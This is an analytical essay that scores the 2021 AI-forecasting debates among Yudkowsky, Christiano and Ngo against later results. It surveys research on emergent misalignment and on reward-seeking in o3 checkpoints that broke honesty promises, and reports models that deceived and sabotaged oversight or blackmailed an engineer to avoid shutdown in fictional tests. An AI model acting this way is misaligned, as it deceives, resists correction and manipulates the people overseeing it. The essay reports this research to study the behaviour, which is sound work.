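On November 3, 2021, Yudkowsky posted a paper about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, compared with the 200 million used to train MuZero. He wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view".

But the two programs had not reached the same level of play. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero. Christiano guessed that efficiency on this test had improved fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold in successive years, which did not surprise him. He also suspected that DeepMind hadn't tried hard on this particular measure. Barnes then heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the main trick before they focused on learning from little data, then ignored it for a while. DeepMind published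 a similar result within days. Yudkowsky told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning credit for having thought the actual outcome more likely. Christiano's rules had predicted the result better, though it was a minor test with little money at stake.

Yudkowsky also asked Christiano what he expected by 2024. Christiano answered quickly and warned that his guesses would be easy to beat.

| Christiano's forecast for 2024 | What happened |
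|---|---|
| Real-time translation about as good as a fairly able bilingual person typing fast | Right. In May 2024 OpenAI showed GPT-4o interpreting between English and Italian |
| No translation in ordinary video calls, because the software would be too awkward | Mostly wrong. Zoom, Teams and Google Meet offered translated captions, often only to paying customers |
| A 1 in 3 chance that Tesla has full self-driving | It did not. Drivers still had to supervise the car |
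| If Tesla fails, a 10% chance that Waymo serves about half of big US cities | It did not. Waymo was open to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles |

This is a decent record, but Yudkowsky gave no competing numbers, and he also thought good machine translation was within reach. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of which of them understood AGI better.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, over how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO gives some of the world's best high-school mathematicians six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, under the human time limits. He put the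 chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%. Christiano measured credibility in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit. If none did, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stood to lose more because he had given gold the lower probability.

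In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialized system that writes proofs in a formal language, helped solve four of the six IMO problems. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet reached gold. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a language model that solved five problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

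Christiano and Yudkowsky had left unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could get gold. A reader of his original post later reported that the market had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed it, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

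The event Christiano gave a 4% chance didn't happen, partly because of how he defined the hardest problem. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, which only five contestants managed, but that was an algebra problem. Under Christiano's definition, if problem 6 was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, then problem 3 counted as the hardest. This applied in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. It had also taken up to three days on some problems, so it would have broken the time limit anyway.

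Christiano had written in advance that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The result is unusually good evidence about takeoff speed, because Christiano doubted a very fast takeoff and said beforehand how far the result should change his estimate. But he also wrote that the bet was weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found the result uninformative because the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved.

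AI went from silver-medal level to gold in a year. Yudkowsky had predicted in September 2021 that AI would take less and less time to get from the lower end of human skill at a task to beyond the top. Christiano had expected that progress to take years, not decades, so the one-year gain fits both views.

### Research mathematics

In the September 2021 log of Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky looked for an event that would fit his view of the future better than Christiano's. He proposed that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, before it had greatly accelerated the economy. He thought AI might do something that spectacular without first becoming a large industry. He also suspected that current methods could prove the hypothesis while still far from AGI.

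Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was within about five years. He thought people might not get around to a proof if things moved fast.

Christiano at first thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that a proof would come before such growth. Yudkowsky explained that he mainly doubted the growth would happen before the world ended. Their probabilities therefore had different conditions, so nobody can score them exactly. The day after giving his odds, Christiano also said that such a proof would not surprise him much. He put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might do, and he expected 7% growth to come late enough to leave plenty of time for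 a proof first. A proof by itself therefore separates the two views less than Yudkowsky had hoped.

On October 4, 2021, in his logged discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo also predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he thought it would need new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics seemed shallower than science, but pointed out that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics. The olympiad gold supports Ngo's forecast for contest problems, though whether the models solved them shallowly is much harder to judge. Yudkowsky had already allowed that a powerful theorem prover might not need general intelligence, so the result doesn't count strongly against either man's theory.

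### Were these just larger GPTs?

Yudkowsky said on September 24, 2021, "I don't see us getting to AGI on Stack More Layers." He thought an AGI might well contain many stacked layers, but that building one would take more big insights, "at least one more big one, maybe 2-4 big ones". This is the most definite version of the claim about the route to AGI. Scoring it requires deciding which changes to GPT-3 count as big.

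Luckily, Christiano had asked him about some. In the September 21 log of Christiano and colleagues, he listed possible changes and had Yudkowsky rate them as small or large. One was "internal stochastic actions trained with reinforce". REINFORCE is a simple method of reinforcement learning. The model makes some random choices and receives a reward $R$, and training then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

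$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{choices}),$$

so that choices followed by a high reward become more likely. Ordinary training on text is nearly the same calculation, with the choices replaced by whatever a person wrote and the reward always equal to 1. Yudkowsky was not sure he was picturing the idea correctly but said it sounded large.

OpenAI trained o1, and the reasoning models that followed, in a broadly similar way. The random choices are the words of the model's reasoning, and the reward can depend on whether the final answer is right. This is not exactly what Christiano described, because the choices appear as text, not as hidden steps inside the network. But he had also said in the same exchange that more layers would be enough, with "maybe changing loss", meaning a different measure of success in training. Reinforcement learning is such a change. Christiano had therefore allowed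 for a development that Yudkowsky would probably have called large.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model without this kind of reasoning. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 37% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, up from 9% for GPT-4o, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. Making the model larger helped a good deal, but training a model to reason helped far more in mathematics.

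The olympiad result came from the same kind of work. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing power while the model runs, rather than a narrow method made for the task. AlphaProof had a different advantage because it wrote formal proofs, which can be checked exactly, so it could try again after each failure. Outsiders cannot tell how much model size, reinforcement learning and search each contributed to the 2025 gold, because the companies publish little about how they build their best models.

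Yudkowsky's claim about the route to AGI holds up if he meant only that enlarging GPT-3 and changing nothing else would not be enough. It holds up less well if he meant that insights were missing. The reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE dates from 1992, and DeepMind had used reinforcement learning in its Go programs years before the dialogues. Researchers had to learn how to make it work on large language models, but that is closer to the gradual engineering Christiano expected than to the discovery of a missing insight. If the first AGI descends from these models, Yudkowsky will have been right that Stack More Layers was not enough, but probably wrong about how much else was missing.

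### An estimate of 10^29 operations

Yudkowsky's rejection of estimates that used the human brain came with numbers. On October 4, 2021, he told Ngo that he did not believe in estimating the cost of AGI as $10^{16}$ operations per training step for $10^{13}$ steps. Multiplied together, these give $10^{29}$ operations. By a standard rule of about six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 took

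$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23},$$

so the estimate called for about 300,000 times as much. He argued that anyone who learned specific facts about how an AGI would use computation would find the comparison with the brain less plausible.

That December Yudkowsky published a long essay against such estimates. Karnofsky replied that he used them to put rough bounds on when transformative AI would arrive, not to pinpoint a date. This is a fair defense, because an estimate can be much too high and still show that AGI will be affordable within a few decades.

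Five years later, the estimate looks much too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under $10^{26}$ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The estimate was more than a thousand times larger than $10^{26}$. If AI at this level is close to human ability, the brain was a poor guide to how much computation AGI would need, as Yudkowsky said, but the comparison proves less if such AI is still far from AGI.

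A supporter of the estimate could answer that it assumed the methods of its time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. Over five years that is a factor of $6^5$, or nearly 7,800, which would reduce $10^{29}$ to about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ and make the original figure look reasonable. But Cotra, who wrote the Open Philanthropy forecast, had assumed much slower gains, with the requirement halving every two or three years.

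Yudkowsky did better on how hardware compares with software progress. In the September log of Christiano and colleagues, he guessed offhand that doubling the hardware would bring AGI about three months closer, while Christiano guessed that a doubling was worth about a year of software progress. At a sixfold gain per year, software provides a doubling about every 4.6 months ($12 \times \ln 2/\ln 6$), which is closer to Yudkowsky's guess. Yudkowsky also expected software to matter increasingly more than hardware as AGI approached, and Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains.

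Yudkowsky said that once spending on an AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to suspect slightly that Christiano was right. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations costs far less than $50 billion, so no single Claude model of that size reaches the first threshold. But Christiano had also said that slow growth of the AI industry would count against him, and the industry grew very fast. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, Xinhua reported. This fits the heavy investment that Christiano's rules predicted before AI transformed the economy.

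### From human ability to disaster

The most important forecast for the speed claim is Yudkowsky's guess that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world. It has no result yet. Even on the generous assumption that GPT-4 was roughly human-level when OpenAI released it in March 2023, the five years would not end until March 2028. If the first such AI came later, or has not come yet, the five years will end later too.

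Christiano had proposed measuring this by how long a given AI would take to improve itself explosively without human help. He guessed that this time was halving about every year. At that constant rate, the first AI that could do it in two years would come about 13 years before the first that could do it in two hours, because 13 halvings reduce two years (17,520 hours) to about two hours. Christiano expected the halvings to speed up once AI did most of the work, which would shorten the interval, but he still thought it would last years.

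Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 would never improve itself explosively, even if it ran a billion times longer. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time needed for this to drop from infinity to something small, while Christiano expected it to drop to something large and then shrink. Neither forecast has been checked, because nobody has let a recent model run on its own for years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano shared one forecast that later events have cast doubt on. Yudkowsky expected no AI to pass a serious Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, before the end of the world. Christiano expected none to pass before the first four-year doubling of world output. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at once. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt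 a persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Christiano had specified a much stricter test, with an unusually skilled judge who could practice and learn what works. The strict forecast may therefore still stand, but AI became humanlike in conversation earlier, and with less upheaval, than either man's view suggested.

### Science papers, and why success is hard to score

The log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion records a forecast Yudkowsky made on October 4, 2021. Ngo had imagined training an AI on scientific papers until it produced credible ideas about nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky tested his confidence by picturing headlines. In the first, GPT-4 had started writing "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct", and he was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". He then imagined GPT-5 a few years later, with the same design as GPT-3 but more layers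 and training, and his answer was "still largely 'nope'".

He was right about GPT-4, which could write something that looked like a paper but could not reliably make it correct. He was also roughly right about GPT-5, released in August 2025. Researchers used it to help with some new results, but it did not regularly produce sound papers by itself. However, it was a reasoning model trained partly by reinforcement learning, so it was not the GPT-5 he had in mind.

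He then considered whether people could use "the shallow stuff in any way whatsoever" to write science papers within five years. He could not rule out that 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute might replace one deep thought an hour. He called this "an imaginable surprise" and added that something can be imaginable and still surprise you. The five years ran out in October 2026. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about this forecast, because he and Ngo both considered mathematics shallower than science.

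Yudkowsky also expected more of a scientist than correct answers. When Ngo asked what inventing nanotechnology would take, Yudkowsky listed discarding old generalizations, finding new ways to represent a question and working out which questions to ask. Solving a well-defined calculation tests little of that. Epoch AI ran a harder test, reported in October 2026 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%.

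Even if a later model passed such tests easily, that would not settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had said in advance how he would interpret such a success. He did not rule out that training on papers could produce a scientist, but he thought success "probably means the system was trained beyond the point of safe shallowness". If he thought beforehand that a successful AI scientist would be deep with 90% probability, learning only that one had succeeded should leave him at 90%.

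Success at science therefore counts more readily against the route claim than against the generalization claim. If a GPT-style model does real science, something close to that design was enough, and fewer ideas were missing than Yudkowsky expected. But if the model succeeded by learning deep, general patterns, he would expect those patterns to make it good at dangerous tasks too. His suspicion that AI without much general intelligence would stall below a "village idiot" at research is similarly hard to test. The AIs of 2026 are far past that point, but he can say that they have general intelligence.

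He said this before the results came in, so it isn't cheating. But anyone testing the generalization claim needs evidence of depth other than success. Yudkowsky suggested one sign of depth when he asked why an AI able to invent nanotechnology would not also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. This sign is nearly useless for language models, because they learn about humans and AIs from their training text whether or not they are good at science. A more informative test would be to train a model on one narrow skill and look for changes in behavior that the training never rewarded.

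## Experiments on whether narrow training produces general goals

The 2021 debate over what training produces mixed together three questions: whether an AI's abilities spread beyond the task it trained on, whether its goals spread, so that an AI trained to do one thing ends up pursuing something broader, and whether its good behavior spreads. Yudkowsky's argument that whatever steers a red car also steers a blue one is only about abilities. He and Soares had separate reasons for their views on goals and good behavior.

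| What might spread | What Yudkowsky and Soares expected | What their critics expected |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | They spread by default, as in the red-car argument | Ngo: less than in humans, since a network has room for many specialized solutions |
| Goals | Hard training instills goals that merely correlate with what it rewards | Ngo: a system trained mainly on prediction lacks much of the machinery for pursuing goals |
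| Good behavior | It doesn't keep up when abilities spread | Christiano: it can last across a wide range of ability. Shah: nobody can be confident either way |

Since 2025, researchers have run controlled experiments on goals and good behavior. These provide little evidence about abilities, because a language model has learned about nearly every subject before the experiments begin. GPT-4o, for example, could describe a bank robbery before anyone trained it to misbehave. A test of the red-car argument would train a model on one hard subject, exclude all text about people from its training, and then measure how well it could outwit people.

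### Insecure code and bad car advice

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

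*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both versions taught the model to write the same code, so the skill can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is what the examples implied about their author. Slipping flaws into a customer's program suggests that the author is untrustworthy in other ways, while writing flawed code for a class doesn't. This differs from the red-car argument, in which an ability spreads because two tasks have the same solution.

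*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation with tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal activity already contained a few directions that corresponded to a misaligned character. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activity, without fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4%.

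Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on narrow data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became just as misaligned, so the fine-tuning was not only undoing OpenAI's safety work. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

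These results show more clearly that training can spread a bad character than that it can spread a goal. Wang and colleagues counted answers that expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but a model can recommend robbing a bank without trying to bring anything about. A less dramatic result of theirs is closer to MIRI's worry. A model they trained on real coding tasks that it could cheat on became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious. Deception and sabotage would be useful for almost any goal, whereas suggesting a Ponzi scheme mostly fits the character of a fictional villain.

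Yudkowsky had also argued that training finds one shared pattern more easily than many separate ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested something similar by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning. They found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This supports Yudkowsky's reasoning, though the evidence concerns behavior rather than ability. But the misalignment was uneven across questions, and the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. The breadth of the effect therefore depends partly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

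### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically to one that tries to score well, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Shah raised this problem in 2021.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI responded,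 so that the model could not simply imitate an AI in the text.

They applied this to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The training run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
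|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it had learned about the grader. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, the checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, so it was not simply more dishonest.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in trivial matters, such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model chose the grader's preference more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more suggestible. To check the method, they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to satisfy a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified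 the right authority each time. Another version, trained to cheat on tests, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Of the experiments so far, this one best supports the view that training for useful work can instill an unintended goal. It is also relevant to Ngo's doubt that an AI would acquire a model of itself unless training strongly pushed it to. In 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit reasoning about grading, two o3 checkpoints wrote about how they would be graded. The models could have learned what graders are from text, but reinforcement learning made that knowledge useful.

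The goal is still modest. Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model's behavior follows what it has learned about the grader. A model can do this without pursuing reward for its own sake or planning beyond its current task. They tested only coding, where they expected the largest effect, and warn that a model might behave differently elsewhere. They also could not rule out that something in the documents favored one authority.

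The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to show which difference mattered, but the result is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker.

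### Theories of why traits spread

Some recent theory tries to say when this should happen. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how a model's traits change during training, and it turned out to be one that biologists use for natural selection. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

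$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and 80% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If a training step makes correct answers 10% more likely, incorrect ones must become 15% less likely to keep the total at 100%. The share of flattering answers then rises from 50% to 52.5%, even though the grader did not check for flattery.

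To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely matched this change. But it is an accounting identity, true of any training, so it can't be used to predict which traits will accompany high reward. Following hints was also a decent way to get the right answer in this experiment, which makes the result less surprising.

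Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, presents another framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They checked it on trained models, but the paper is mainly theoretical.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI can do well in each environment by learning the skill specific to it or by working out what the grader rewards. Suppose the second approach works somewhat better at first and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do. Each added environment then trains that approach further, and with enough environments it becomes dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that training finds one shared pattern before many separate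 ones. It also suggests that Ngo's narrowly trained AI would be less likely to seek reward.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, some of which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. In the model, for instance, getting better at a task does not help an AI that reasons about the grader. Also, not every widely useful habit is dangerous. One reader commented that arithmetic generalizes well too, and that nobody would call it reward-seeking.

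### Teaching good behavior

The result least expected on MIRI's view comes from Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic study had found that models from many developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Across three kinds of dilemma, this cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this training, to about 1%.

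They then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations, compared with 85 million in the larger set of temptations. In these conversations, the AI gave careful advice to users who described their own ethical dilemmas, and it faced no temptation itself. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated check for many kinds of misbehavior. The good behavior had therefore carried over from giving advice in a chat to the quite different situation of acting alone with access to a company's email.

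Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary run (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one given the same amount of reinforcement learning without the addition. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating. This mirrors Wang and colleagues' finding that training on bad health advice makes a model worse in general.

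Both experiments count against a strong version of Soares's argument, which holds that good values have no simple pattern for training to find. They make the replies that Shah and Christiano gave in 2021 and 2022 look more plausible. Training on human text seems to give a model some general notion of good conduct, which further training can strengthen. Yudkowsky predicted, more specifically, that corrigibility would not carry over. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model was more open to correction in new conversations, but accepting a correction in conversation is much easier than accepting shutdown when there is a strong reason to avoid it.

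Good behavior doesn't always spread easily to new situations, though, so training against a test can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than some later models in unfamiliar situations.

Højmark's experiment raises a harder problem, which is that a model whose only goal is a good verdict from the grader should also do well on tests of honesty if it recognizes them as tests. A better-behaved model would be expected to score higher on 44 evaluations, but so would a model that had become better at working out what evaluators want. This objection applies less to Kutasov's advice conversations, because they used no reinforcement learning and did not resemble the tests. But those tests were also fictional, and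 a model might recognize that.

### Prediction and reinforcement

Ngo's optimism was based on GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. Nearly all the models in these experiments were trained further as chat assistants, so the results aren't direct evidence about pure predictors, though some of the comparisons help.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on human-written documents related to the models' misaligned characters did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

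This partly supports Ngo, since a model can evidently learn from text about bad people without becoming like them. But the question-and-answer training was also text prediction and used the same loss. The danger seems to depend less on the kind of computation than on whether the text puts the assistant itself in the bad role, though the wording of machine-written answers may also matter.

Models can also learn bad behavior from predicting text. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's reinforcement learning was mostly not what taught Claude to blackmail people. They think Claude's safety training had covered chats but not autonomous work, and that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than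 Claude. Training on documents about how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Text prediction and reinforcement learning can both contribute to misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and gives the model no villainous text to copy. They suggest that training may have drawn on a character the model already contained. Models learn many possible characters from text, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever one earns the most reward. Rewarding honesty can therefore make a model more honest, while rewarding only finished tasks can produce a model like the late o3 checkpoint.

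Ngo was therefore right about predictors that can play many characters and have no obvious goal of their own. But companies soon moved beyond such systems, adding reinforcement learning because it makes models better at valuable work. Yudkowsky had said that an AI good enough at profitable tasks would be more dangerous than a theorem prover, and training on such tasks creates the pressure to please a grader.

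### Stronger models

None of these models could overpower people, as the AI MIRI had in mind could, and Kutasov and colleagues say that models cannot yet cause a catastrophe through failures such as blackmail. A model that behaves well when it is too weak to win a conflict might still behave badly when it is strong enough to win. It is also possible that a weak model behaves badly because it is following a fictional villain's script, and stronger models that understand their situation better may not do the same.

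The trends are more informative than any single result, but they differ. Reward-seeking increased during o3's training, and Højmark and colleagues expect more of it as companies scale up reinforcement learning and models get better at recognizing when a grader is present. Anthropic used its new methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but it tested them systematically only on its small and medium-sized models.

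Christiano replied to the sharp left turn argument that developers can keep correcting a model as it improves. A reward-seeker would make this harder, because it would show no bad behavior until its trainers rewarded the wrong thing or stopped watching. But Højmark's method detected reward-seeking in a model that could not yet do much harm by it. Shah's view in 2021, unlike Soares's, implied that researchers could learn about dangerous AI from weaker systems, and the experiments support Shah's view on this point.

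## What language models in use have shown about safety and usefulness

In 2021 Ngo and Christiano expected AI to do a lot of useful work, some of it on alignment, before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky expected any AI useful enough to save the world to already be dangerous. Companies have since spent several years using language models for real work, so there is now evidence from outside the laboratory.

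Most of that work has little bearing on the dispute. Yudkowsky claimed that safe AI could not stop a careless rival from building something worse, not that it would be useless for everything, and this is consistent with models writing good software. Their use in AI research is more relevant to the dispute. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was among the most dangerous jobs to give an AI, whereas Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI progress, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

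### How much AI research the models can do

OpenAI's researchers give many tasks to agents, programs in which a language model works toward a goal by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished these tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
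|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended heavily on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

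In a survey of 101 OpenAI employees, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

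Two experiments tested research judgment more directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental computing power, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be small. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

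In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more of the decisions to the AI. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

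The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, often for the same faults the authors later found, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

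Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and Opus 5.5 is newer than either model tested. The experiments also measured different things. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied a problem and a score to improve, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a scientist must be able to figure out which questions to ask, and the agents were weakest at a similar skill.

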